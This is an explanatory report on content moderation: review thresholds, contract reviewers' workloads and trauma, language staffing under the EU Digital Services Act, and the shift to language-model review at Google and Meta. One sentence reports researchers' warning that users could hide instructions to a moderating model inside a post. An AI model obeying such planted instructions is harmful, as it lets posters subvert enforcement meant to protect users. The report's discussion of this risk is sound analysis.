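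They also simulated 500,000 periods in which the number of reviewers switched between nine and two. Regret stayed close to zero under their rule but was much higher under every policy that ignored the queue, including one that adjusted to staffing and the flow of new posts. These results support their main claim, but the simulation included only two types of post and no traffic from a real platform.

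*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) applies feedback to the whole platform, not just the queue. Its simulated moderator combines different interventions and adjusts them as it observes their effects. In two scenarios, this approach produced the lowest overall losses of the strategies tested, and the platform recovered much better from an outside shock.

### Learning only from reviewed posts

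The choice of what to review also affects what the classifier can learn. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, when reviewers find a violation, they record which policy the post broke, and this label becomes training data. Posts that no one reviews get no label, so the classifier learns only from cases that an earlier version of the system sent to people. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

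Lykouris and Weng give an example in which this goes badly. Half of all text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the software initially estimates that videos are neutral on average. Texts stay visible much longer than videos, so an unreviewed text can do more harm, and the text queue is always longer than the video queue. The software sends reviewers posts from the longer queue first, so with high probability they never see a video. Without any data on videos, the software keeps its initial estimate and leaves them all up.

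In a simulation of this kind, reviewers saw none of the roughly 38,000 videos that arrived. The algorithm leaned toward reviewing unfamiliar types of post, which is a standard way to make software explore. The method failed because it counted only the value of reviewing the current post and left out how the resulting label could improve decisions about later posts.

The solution was a second queue for posts whose type the software could not yet classify with confidence. It held one post at a time, which went to the next available reviewer. With this queue, the software soon learned that most videos were harmful. The queue added little review time, which makes it one of the more practical ideas in the paper. Ofcom's advice to sample content that filters have passed serves a similar purpose.

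The problem and the solution are both simpler in the model than they would be in practice. Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers make no errors and that the harmfulness of each type of content never changes, but scammers and organised groups constantly change their methods. A type that the software had learned to treat as safe might need fresh labels a month later.

Moderation software can also learn reviewers' mistakes. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies what happens when the people who decide the hard cases also supply the training labels. Suppose 80% of reviewers are no better than a coin toss on posts about one group but perfect on posts about another, and the other 20% have the opposite weakness. If the software picks a reviewer at random, decisions are right 60% of the time for the first group and 90% for the second.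 The paper proves that training on these decisions does not narrow the gap, because the training process treats the majority's view as correct.

The proposed remedy is for the company to use what it already knows about its reviewers, such as their backgrounds, to match them with suitable posts from the start. Collecting more labels from the same badly matched reviewers would not help.

### Meta asks for more confidence

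In a January 2025 video, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta's filters would need much higher confidence before removing a post (transcribed in Hendrix, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*). He called this a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer posts and accounts by mistake.

Under the two-threshold rule, this means giving more weight to wrongful removals. At *r* = 0.5, doubling *W* from 5 to 10 raises the upper threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 and leaves the lower one unchanged. Posts that score between 0.90 and 0.95 should then go to reviewers. Without more reviewers, these posts either displace others from the queue or remain up.

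Meta had reason to think its old settings were too aggressive. It estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, welcomed the admission that automated flagging had caused errors, and pointed to reports that some of these errors had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would apply the less aggressive approach to everyone, not only to contested topics in American politics.

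According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company raised its confidence thresholds, switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes and, in some cases, required several layers of review before removal. It estimates that mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025.

Meta had also begun using language models to take posts out of review queues when it was highly confident that they were harmless. This leaves reviewers more time for doubtful posts, but no reviewer labels the posts that the models clear.

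The losses appeared across a range of policies, as Meta acted on less content and found a smaller share of it before users reported it. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, action against hateful conduct on Facebook and Instagram fell from 7.4 million posts in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the same quarter of 2025, and action against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million.

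Most prevalence figures barely changed. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a burst of sharing in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, a relative increase of roughly 30% to 50%, and Meta accepted that its effort to reduce mistakes was partly responsible.

The halving of Meta's mistakes refers only to the United States, and the prevalence figures do not isolate that country. Meta also loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender in the same month, so some posts that counted as violations in 2024 no longer did in 2025 and dropped out of both the removal totals and the prevalence figures. The figures therefore do not show that Meta halved its mistakes with almost no increase in violating content.

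## Contract reviewers and the pressure of volume

A post that scores between the two thresholds waits for a frontline reviewer. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) gives one of the fullest accounts of the job. It draws on interviews with Facebook executives and people who used to review posts for the company's contractors. Four of the five former reviewers Barrett quotes by name were suing over the work or considering a lawsuit. Facebook refused his requests to visit a site, so he could not watch the work.

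### A shift at the screen

Facebook began outsourcing review around 2010, when user reports outgrew its own small team. Dave Willner, who helped write its early rules, told Barrett that the reasons were cost and flexibility. By 2020 contractors such as Accenture, Genpact and CPL Resources ran more than 20 sites for the company, with large hubs in India, Ireland and the Philippines.

Christopher Gray joined CPL in Dublin in 2017, at €12.98 an hour. He started on a queue of suspected pornography from around the world, while colleagues worked on queues for hate speech, graphic violence or terrorist propaganda. He could ignore each item, delete it, or mark it as disturbing, which put a warning screen over it.

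The rules behind those choices are very specific. Monika Bickert, then Facebook's head of policy, said her team wanted to leave reviewers as little discretion as possible because handling billions of posts a day required consistency. Such a rule works as a decision tree. Facebook's hate speech rule in 2020 banned direct attacks on people based on characteristics such as race or religion. A reviewer had to decide whether a post attacked anyone, whether the target was a group of people, whether the attack concerned a listed characteristic, and whether it took a banned form, such as a comparison with insects. With the shopkeeper's photograph, he would recognise the slur at once but struggle to decide whether she was attacking anyone.

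Gray remembered his training as eight days of "pretty cursory" slides. Meta now says reviewers get at least 80 hours with a live instructor, then practise in a copy of the review system. It also gives them a tool that highlights slurs used in their region. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), a study based on workshops with 33 moderation professionals, describes reviewers who must memorise complex, often revised policies and still decide each case in seconds.

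Gray's team leaders set an average handling time of 30 to 60 seconds, which came to 600 to 800 items in a shift. When the queue backed up, he would "blast through" 1,000. Facebook told Barrett that its contractors did not enforce quotas and encouraged reviewers to take as long as they needed. That is hard to reconcile with Gray's account, unless his team leaders considered their daily "game plans" less binding than quotas.

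Another CPL reviewer, Valera Zaicev, worked under both a low daily target and a high one. In his first year he sat in Facebook's own Dublin building, handling threats and hate speech from the former Soviet republics. His target was 60 to 80 items a day, or six to eight minutes each, and Facebook employees who knew the region were there to advise him. CPL then moved him to its own building, where the target was 350 items a day, or about 80 seconds each, and his new supervisors did not know the region's slurs or armed groups. Zaicev said that reviewers under this pressure tended to leave up posts that perhaps should have come down. His experience suggests that speed and access to expertise both matter, but the two changed together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

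### Three million items a day

Barrett counted 15,000 reviewers for Facebook and Instagram, about 10,000 for YouTube and other Google products, and about 1,500 for Twitter. On Facebook, users and software flagged more than three million items a day. If the 15,000 reviewers had split three million items equally, each would have had 200 a day, or 144 seconds per item in an eight-hour shift without breaks. If they worked five days a week, about 10,700 would have been at work on an average day, leaving 103 seconds per item.

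That is still two to three times what Gray had. Slow queues like Zaicev's first one probably account for part of the gap, and some items need more than one review. So the average is a poor guide to any one reviewer's day.

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg conceded that Facebook's reviewers made the wrong call in "more than one out of every 10 cases". Barrett applied a 10% error rate to the three million items flagged each day and got 300,000 daily mistakes. That figure is best read as an order of magnitude, because the error rate was a minimum and some flagged items may not have reached a human reviewer.

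Barrett recommended that the platforms double the number of reviewers and employ them directly. Doubling the workforce would double the time available for each item if the number of items stayed the same. Direct employment might have restored the kind of expert advice that Zaicev lost.

### What an audit score measures

Quality auditors recheck a sample of each reviewer's decisions. In 2020 Facebook generally set its sites a target of 98% "accuracy", and each reviewer had a score too. Gray and another CPL reviewer, Sean Burke, said the company dismissed them when their scores fell to the mid-90s. Meta still audits random samples of reviewers' decisions (Meta, 2025).

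The score measured how often a reviewer's decisions matched an auditor's. Gray once deleted a picture of a baby with closed eyes and limp arms, and an adult's foot pressing on its chest, because he thought it showed a violent death. The auditor thought there was too little evidence that the baby was dead, so the picture went back up and Gray's decision counted as an error. The auditor also had to agree with the reason for a decision, which reviewers chose from a long menu. A reviewer who rightly deleted a post could still lose a point for choosing the wrong reason.

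A site can have a 98% target and still have an error rate above 10%. If 95% of posts are easy and the reviewer and auditor always agree on them, the reviewer can get 40% of the hard posts wrong and still score 98%. An auditor who misreads the hard posts in the same way would raise the score further. The platform relies on people mainly for those hard posts, and the score is least informative about them. Drawing more of the sample from doubtful posts would make the score more informative, but it would also lower scores, so a contractor with a 98% target has little reason to want it.

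Small samples make audit scores noisy. If an auditor checks 50 decisions, a reviewer can have at most one disagreement and still meet a 98% target. A reviewer whose true agreement rate is exactly 98% will miss the target in about 26% of such samples, and one whose true rate is 95% will meet it in about 28%.

Reviewers could also contest their marks, which they called "getting their points back". Clifford Jeudy, who worked for the contractor Cognizant in Tampa, Florida, estimated that he had two thirds of his errors overturned. At that rate, a reviewer with an initial score of 94% would end up at 98%. His former colleague Debrynna Garrett said disputes in Tampa led to shouting and occasionally to a fist fight. Cognizant replied that it investigated all threats of violence thoroughly and dismissed people where necessary.

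These incentives affect decisions on doubtful posts. The reviewer of the shopkeeper's post, for example, might think it 60% likely that she is condemning the slur, but 80% likely that an auditor would call the caption an attack. He would leave the post up on his own judgment, but deleting it is more likely to help his score. If he deletes it and the auditor agrees, the decision counts as accurate and becomes a training label, so the classifier learns from reviewers' guesses about what auditors will decide.

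### Why waits grow so fast near full capacity

Imagine one reviewer who clears 100 items an hour. That is 36 seconds each, the pace of an 800-item shift. Items arrive at random moments, and some take much longer than others. Let ρ be the share of her time in use, which is arrivals divided by capacity. In the standard model of such a queue, the average number of items in front of her, including the one on her screen, is ρ/(1 − ρ). A new item has to wait for all of them:

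| Arrivals per hour | Time in use | Items ahead | Average wait |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 50% | 1 | 36 seconds |
| 80 | 80% | 4 | 2.4 minutes |
| 90 | 90% | 9 | 5.4 minutes |
| 95 | 95% | 19 | 11.4 minutes |
| 99 | 99% | 99 | 59.4 minutes |

If reviewers can handle 100 posts in a given period and posts arrive at random, an increase from 90 arrivals to 99 adds 10% to the work but makes the average wait 11 times longer. The wait grows so much because reviewers have almost no spare time left to clear a backlog, as in Facebook's simulation of its Texas reviewers. Ranking the queue by severity changes which posts wait but has little effect on the average wait.

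If the reviewer speeds up to 1,000 items a shift, as Gray sometimes did, she spends 29 seconds on each item, seven fewer than before, and clears 125 an hour. With 99 arrivals an hour, the average wait drops from 59 minutes to less than two. A manager sees the shorter wait the same day, but the extra mistakes come to light only if an audit or an appeal catches them.

Large teams cope with volume better than single reviewers. Ten reviewers who share one queue of 900 items an hour are each as busy as one reviewer with 90, but the average wait is about 24 seconds, because a new item goes to whoever is free first. Sharing a queue requires reviewers who can all handle the same posts, and only a few reviewers may be able to read posts in a small language.

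### Psychological harm

Gray's contractor later moved him to a queue of urgent material. He saw gunmen shoot a row of captives, a crowd stone a woman to death, and people torture animals. He and Burke developed insomnia, nightmares and anxiety, and both said doctors had diagnosed them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Jeudy had to watch and remove the Christchurch video several times. Burke said the worst images came back hundreds or thousands of times. Hash matching can reduce this repeated exposure.

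Gray sued CPL and Facebook in Ireland in 2019. Facebook denied liability, and CPL declined to discuss its clients. In May 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a similar claim in California by more than 10,000 current and former reviewers in the United States, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement averaged less than $5,200 per reviewer before lawyers' fees. Each reviewer would qualify for $1,000 towards medical screening, and those with evidence of serious harm could receive up to $50,000.

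Reviewers and the companies that employed them described the support at these sites very differently. Jeudy called the counselling in Tampa "a joke" and said the counsellor was often absent. Cognizant said counsellors were on site 12 hours a day, seven days a week. Gray recalled yoga, finger painting and three sessions with a counsellor who kept asking about his "strategy". Accenture asked reviewers to sign a form acknowledging that the work could lead to PTSD. It told Barrett that the form was meant to keep staff informed and that nobody suffered consequences for refusing to sign.

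In 2019 Facebook required contractors to offer counselling during all working hours and a 24-hour helpline, and it gave reviewers tools to blur images, mute sound and remove colour. Its contracts now require psychological support, which can include individual and group sessions and clinical services.

This evidence shows that the work injured some people, but not how many. The former reviewers were not a random sample, and Facebook would not share the first results of its audits of contractors. Barrett stopped short of blaming outsourcing for the trauma. He thought the material could harm anyone who watched it all day, and that outsourced sites tended to provide too little care.

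Facebook would not give a figure for reviewer turnover. Its head of outsourced operations, Arun Chandra, said that few reviewers left, partly because they were proud of protecting people, but Barrett heard that reviewers rarely lasted more than a year or two. If the average stay were 18 months, a site would have to replace two thirds of its reviewers every year and train the newcomers in rules that keep changing.

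### Who reads which language

Facebook's worst known failure of language coverage was in Myanmar. While the army and its allies drove more than 700,000 Rohingya Muslims out of the country, Facebook had at most a few reviewers who could read Burmese, and at first it ignored warnings from local groups. United Nations investigators said in March 2018 that Facebook had played a "determining role". Facebook later arranged for more than 100 Burmese-language reviewers to be hired and built hate speech classifiers for the language. Critics in Myanmar still wanted to know where these reviewers worked and how many covered the country's minority languages, but Facebook said it was withholding such details for security reasons.

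In the EU, platforms can no longer keep all of these numbers to themselves. As DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains, the DSA requires the largest platforms to report their moderation staff for each official EU language. Meta listed 7,932 reviewers for Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025. A comparison with Facebook's monthly users in the countries where people mainly speak each language shows how unevenly Meta had spread them:

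| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users | Users per reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| German (Germany and Austria) | 635 | 37.1 million | 58,000 |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 106,000 |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 181,000 |
| Danish | 23 | 4.4 million | 191,000 |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 367,000 |

Meta had three reviewers for Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. If the Latvian reviewers each work 40 hours a week, they can cover at most 120 of its 168 hours. No second Maltese reviewer is listed who could hear an appeal. About 4,600 other reviewers worldwide handle posts in which language hardly matters, such as nudity, but they can do little to help review an insult written in Latvian.

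Spanish and Portuguese accounted for 5,199 of the 7,932, or about two thirds. Meta notes that its teams in these languages cover posts from around the world, so the total probably overstates how many people were working on European posts.

User counts are also unreliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first reports that eight platforms filed under the EU's new standard format and found data problems in all of them. YouTube, for example, claimed 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Ratios of users to reviewers can reveal large gaps, but small differences between them mean little.

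The number of posts is a better measure of reviewers' workload than the number of users. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares reviewer numbers from 2023 and 2024 with the volume of posts in each language, using the tweets from the Twitter study and about 26,000 random YouTube videos. On X (formerly Twitter), Italian and Bulgarian had similar numbers of reviewers, although there were 78 times as many Italian posts. Per post, Spanish and Arabic each had about 7% as many reviewers as English, and Portuguese had 9%. About 16 million EU users of X lived in countries with no reviewer for the national language. YouTube did much better. Most EU languages there had more reviewers per video than English, though Spanish and Portuguese again had fewer. The tweets predate the staffing figures by a year or more, but no plausible shift in posting would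 explain a 78-fold difference.

Tonneau and colleagues estimated that, at Twitter's reported staffing levels in late 2023, human moderators could have reviewed about 1% of hateful tweets in Spanish and 25% in German. The estimate assumes that three moderators read each tweet and that each reads 100 tweets an hour. With one moderator per tweet, the same staff could review three times as many tweets, but they would find less than three times as many hateful ones, because the extra tweets would come from further down the ranking, where fewer are hateful.

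Software cannot easily fill these gaps. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, and says all four lack the training data that accurate models need. When few reviewers work in a language, they also tend to produce few new labels for its classifiers.

### Fewer reviewers in Europe

In October 2024, TikTok reported 6,354 EU moderators for the first half of that year. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) noted that even then the company had no Maltese or Irish language specialists, and that it was cutting English, French and German reviewers while adding people not assigned to a language. According to Social Media Today, the total for the first half of 2026 was 3,738, which was 64 more than in the previous six months but 41% fewer than in the first half of 2024. With 189 million EU users, TikTok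 now has about 50,600 users per moderator. Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps* had earlier put the figure at about 22,600.

A platform can cut reviewers without lengthening waits if software takes over enough of the work. In the first half of 2026, automation handled 94.1% of TikTok's roughly 104 million removals without human review. But software usually takes over the quick items. Suppose that 80% of the items in a queue need 20 seconds each and the rest need two minutes. If software takes all the quick items, the queue shrinks by 80%, but the reviewers' work shrinks by only 40%. A 41% cut in staff would then leave the remaining reviewers slightly busier than before, and they would see only hard cases. Their average handling time would triple from 40 seconds to two minutes, so a contractor that kept the old speed target would be asking them to rush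 the posts that need thought.

Social Media Today reports that Meta's EU moderation workforce has also shrunk, from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in the company's figures for the first half of 2026, as Meta moves review from contractors to AI.

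## Replacing human reviewers with automated ones

In March 2020 YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic and let software do part of their work. This created a natural experiment, a comparison that no researcher had planned.

Before the pandemic, YouTube's software flagged suspicious videos and people checked them. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (YouTube, 2020) reports that reviewers found no violation in millions of flagged videos every quarter. With few reviewers left, YouTube could remove only the videos they had time to check, which would leave more violations up, or let the software remove videos by itself, which would cause more mistakes. It let the software remove them. Removals for suspected violent extremism or danger to children, where YouTube knowingly accepted lower accuracy, more than tripled.

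Tubefilter (2020) reported the totals, from which the last two rows follow:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but their success rate doubled, as one would expect if the software was making more mistakes. It is harder to tell how many more it made. YouTube reversed 161,000 removals. If the removals that nobody appealed had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 5.6 million removals would have been mistakes. The true figure was probably well below that, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have done nothing wrong. However, some users had less reason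 to appeal, because YouTube had mostly stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can cost users their channels, for removals that no person had reviewed.

YouTube also removed human reviewers from the process at the same time as it set the software to flag more content, so the figures don't show how accurate the software would have been at its usual settings. The figures also don't measure how much violating content the software missed, and lockdown may have changed what people uploaded.

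Facebook sent its reviewers home in the same month, with different results. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reported that Facebook acted on 911,000 posts about suicide and self-injury in the second quarter, down from 1.7 million in the first. The lack of reviewers can't explain the whole decline, because the figure had been 5 million at the end of 2019, before the lockdowns. On Instagram, the number of posts acted on in the same category rose from 277,400 to 1.3 million in the third quarter, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020). By then many reviewers were working again, but Facebook had also improved some of its automation.

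Nobody can compare Facebook's error rate with YouTube's for this period. EFF noted that Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter and Facebook very few, because the company had restricted them.

By September YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said machines could not be as precise as people, Tubefilter reported.

### How a language model reviews a post

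When a rule changes, people usually have to label new examples before engineers can retrain a classifier. A large language model can take the written rule as input along with the post, so staff can change how it judges posts by editing the rule. It can also give reasons for its verdict, although a plausible reason may not be what produced the verdict.

Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, tested automated review at Google. They gave a model one of the company's policies as a numbered list, followed by a comment, and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the comment broke the policy. The probability it assigned to "yes" served as a score, so staff could set thresholds for it as they would for a classifier.

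The test used 50,000 English comments that Google's reviewers had already judged. About 10,000 broke each of four policies, and another 10,000 broke none. Without examples in the prompt, the larger of two models agreed with the reviewers on 87% to 98% of comments, depending on the policy. With the five most similar past cases added to each prompt, it agreed on 90% to 98%. The model, PaLM 2, is several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. The paper is more useful for how it tested different ways of using such a model.

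Because the instructions are easy to change, they are also easy to make worse. Accuracy on election misinformation was 94.0% when one of the five examples had the wrong label, compared with 98.7% when the researchers hand-picked five correct examples. Putting all four policies into a single 40-clause prompt cut accuracy on the last policy listed, again election misinformation, from 98.3% to 84.6%.

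To handle the shopkeeper's post, staff could add a sentence to the prompt saying that people may repeat a slur to condemn it, but the model would still have to recognise that her caption was bitter. Google's model received only the text of each comment, whereas the reviewers could also see the page it appeared on and the rest of the conversation. When the researchers tried to judge a sample of the harmless comments without that context, they could not decide on 15% of them.

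### Five ways to combine a model with people

Thomas and colleagues set out five arrangements. They tested the first four by simulating queues in which half of the comments broke a rule, and the last in a live queue:

| Arrangement | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filter | Clears harmless items before people see the queue | Cleared 55–98% of harmless comments while passing on 99% of violations |
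| Fast escalation | Sends clear violations for action without waiting for a reviewer | Caught 49–99.7% of violations at a precision of 95% |
| Full automation | Decides every item | Agreed with reviewers on 90–98% of comments |
| Second opinion | Checks reviewers' verdicts and sends disagreements to more people | Disagreed with reviewers on 7.4% of comments |
| Assistance | Highlights words that may break a rule | Raised reviewers' recall by 9 percentage points and precision by 11 |

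The pre-filter also had a live trial on 2,700 items from a queue of user reports, about 90% of which were unfounded. The model's decisions did not affect the posts, but they would have spared reviewers 41.5% of the items while passing on 95.1% of the violations. In a queue of 1,000 reports with 100 violations, the model would clear about 415 reports, including five violations, and people would review the other 585.

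That is a large saving, but the model cleared only about 46% of harmless comments in the live queue, compared with at least 85% in the simulation at the same recall. The live task was harder because one prompt had to cover more than 20 policies, which the researchers had worded broadly to avoid missing harmful comments.

Fast escalation is riskier because nobody checks content before it is removed. For harassment, the model caught 49% of violations at a precision of 95%. If it made mistakes at the same rate in a queue where only one item in ten broke a rule, its precision would fall to about 69%. The researchers could not reach 99% precision for hate speech or harassment at any threshold, which they suspected was partly due to errors in the original labels.

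To examine those errors, the researchers reread 400 of the comments on which the model and the reviewers disagreed. On hate speech, they sided with the model in 49% of cases and with the reviewers in 43%. On violent extremism, they sided with the reviewers in 50% and with the model in 34%, and the rest lacked context. The researchers were not trained reviewers, but the result suggests that measuring a model by its agreement with people understates its accuracy in some areas. The result also makes the second opinion attractive, because neither the model nor the reviewers were reliably right when they disagreed.

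The gains from highlighting are less certain. The same volunteers reviewed more than 500 items without highlights and then, over the next two weeks, more than 500 others with them. They didn't work faster with highlights. There was also no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from the second set of items being easier. Highlights could also bias reviewers towards the model's view.

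Thomas and colleagues thought full automation was less suitable than the other arrangements for the models they had. They added that a platform that did automate a queue should not send appeals back to the same model. They also warned that a user could hide instructions to the model inside a post, or bury a violation in a long stretch of harmless text. But automation was much cheaper, as they estimated that a human label cost roughly 100 times as much as a model's.

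### Meta moves from tests to replacement

Meta has gone further towards full automation. In May 2025 it reported that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", which it did not name. That December it said that, in one test, the latest models had detected celebrity impersonation better than both its existing automation and its human review.

On 19 March 2026 it announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified these systems as tools built on large language models. Meta published several results from early tests, each with a different comparison:

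| Result | Compared with | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Found twice as much adult sexual solicitation, with over 60% fewer mistakes | Meta's review teams | Number of posts, and either side's error rate |
| Stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details | Review teams, which had caught none of them | Total attempts, and false alarms |
| Cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7% | Views without the new system, presumably | Length and size of the test |

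The scam results are the most persuasive, because a model can combine clues that a person looking at one item might not connect. In one case, it detected an account takeover from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Meta also said that the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. It gave no error rates by language, however, so the coverage figure doesn't show how accurate the systems are in each one.

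In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta said it would compare each AI system with its most experienced reviewers and adopt the system only after it had consistently beaten existing methods in every test. People would still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

Meta then cut about 8,000 jobs in the spring, or 10% of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees to different work, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Some, but not all, of these people worked in moderation.

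In late June the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over half of the review requests at Meta that would otherwise have gone to people. Older software already handled most removals, so these requests make up much less than half of all moderation decisions, though they probably include many of the harder ones. Meta wanted AI to do 90% of the work for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), heise's summary of the report. Social Media Today described the 90% as a target for review tasks in general.

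The newspaper's sources said the main motive was to save billions of dollars to help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denied this and cited quality as its reason. Some employees thought the rollout was too fast and that the company lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected this criticism too.

Meta had trained the models partly on reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals. As models take over more of this work, people will produce fewer new decisions for later models to learn from. Employees also had to switch from Google's Gemini to Meta's own model, Muse Spark. Thomas and colleagues had warned that instructions tuned for one model may work less well with another, so good results with Gemini might not carry over to Muse Spark.

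### What "13% fewer mistakes" means

Meta's best-known claim is that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans, on average, and find 10% more violations. These figures appeared in the June coverage, including The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which attributed them to tests since March. Meta repeated them in July, and again in November as the result of its "latest tests". It has not said which model produced them.

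Suppose reviewers find 700 violations and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. On the most natural reading, the new systems would find 770 violations and wrongly remove 87 harmless posts. That would be an achievement, since changing the threshold alone would rarely improve both numbers.

But Meta has not explained what it counts as a mistake, how many posts it tested or who decided which side was right. An average can also hide large differences between policies. If two policies counted equally, 40% fewer mistakes on scams and 14% more on hate speech would average to 13% fewer. The November statement also refers only to "humans", and beating Meta's most experienced reviewers would be much more impressive than beating contractors with 30 seconds per post.

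Even if the figures are right, 87 of every 100 mistakes remain. If cheaper review led Meta to check 20% more posts of the same kind, it would make about 4% more mistakes than before. The mistakes may also be more concentrated, because a single model with fixed settings that misreads a joke will tend to misread every copy of it, while a human reviewer may understand a copy that a colleague misread.

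Results from the live platforms are hard to attribute to the new systems. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with closing enforcement gaps and so reducing adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had announced in March that the company would use AI to help measure prevalence from its next reports, so some of the fall could come from the change in measurement. Meta had previously attributed an apparent rise on Instagram to changes in how it trained the reviewers who label the samples. The company also publishes a precision figure, but it covers all removals, both human and automated.

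### Wrongful bans and smaller teams

In March 2026 Meta flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for breaking its rules on fraud. Hanson ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her she could not ask for another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a New York Times investigation, describes the appeal as automated. If so, Hanson did not get the human decision Meta promised that same month. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals.

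Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised, so these cases are weak evidence about the accuracy of the new models. They are better evidence of what happens when a user cannot reach a person with the power to correct a mistake.

Employees described the same difficulty to the Guardian in November. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's report of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff. One employee kept trying to reach certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Employees also said that the AI handled nuance badly, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. They are well placed to notice such failures, but a few anonymous accounts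 cannot establish an error rate.

bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds a count by the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is roughly a sixfold rise in the monthly rate. A count like this depends on which cases reach the group, and it does not separate decisions by language models from those by older tools or people. Meta denied any political bias.

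The Oversight Board's co-chairs cautiously welcomed the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues thought that the new systems could reduce wrongful removals, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare reviewers some of the worst material. They also warned that AI still struggled with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that mistakes could be disastrous in a crisis. They urged Meta to publish the results of its tests and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, so that outsiders could see how the models performed in different cultures and conflict zones.

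By October the Oversight Board had early, confidential access to the deployment. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board announced a study that will draw on that access and asked the public, among other things, when LLMs should pass a post to a person.

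## Specialist teams and rules applied only on escalation

Some posts require knowledge or authority that the first reviewer, whether a person or a language model, doesn't have. Meta sends these posts to specialists, and only specialists may apply some of its rules.

### What specialists have that frontline reviewers lack

The most obvious advantage of specialist teams is local knowledge. The Oversight Board's *Errors in Meta’s Enforcement Against Viral Video From Nigeria* concerns a video that put men alleged to be gay at risk. The men were speaking Igbo, a language with millions of speakers in Nigeria that Meta does not support for routine review. Meta's software mistook Igbo for English and its human reviewers mistook it for Swahili, according to ABC News' *Meta’s Oversight Board says viral video left on Facebook threatened LGBTQ+ people*. Meta sends posts in unsupported languages to reviewers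 who cover several languages and rely on machine translation. A Nigerian specialist would probably have recognised Igbo at once.

Specialists can also look at the account behind a post. If the specialist who removed the shopkeeper's photograph had opened her profile, he might have seen that the shop was hers. Lawyers help when a post is legal in one country but illegal in another. The platform may then block it only where the law requires.

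Frontline reviewers must apply the rules as written, but more senior staff can sometimes depart from them. In an earlier version of its standards, quoted by Gizmodo Australia, Facebook said that it sometimes followed the spirit of a rule when it had more context. Under its newsworthiness allowance, Meta can leave up a post that breaks a rule if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. It did so only 68 times worldwide in the year to June 2022, according to the Oversight Board's *India sexual harassment video* (2023). The Board thought the allowance could apply to that video, in which the victim was not identifiable, but called the allowance inadequate for handling such cases at scale.

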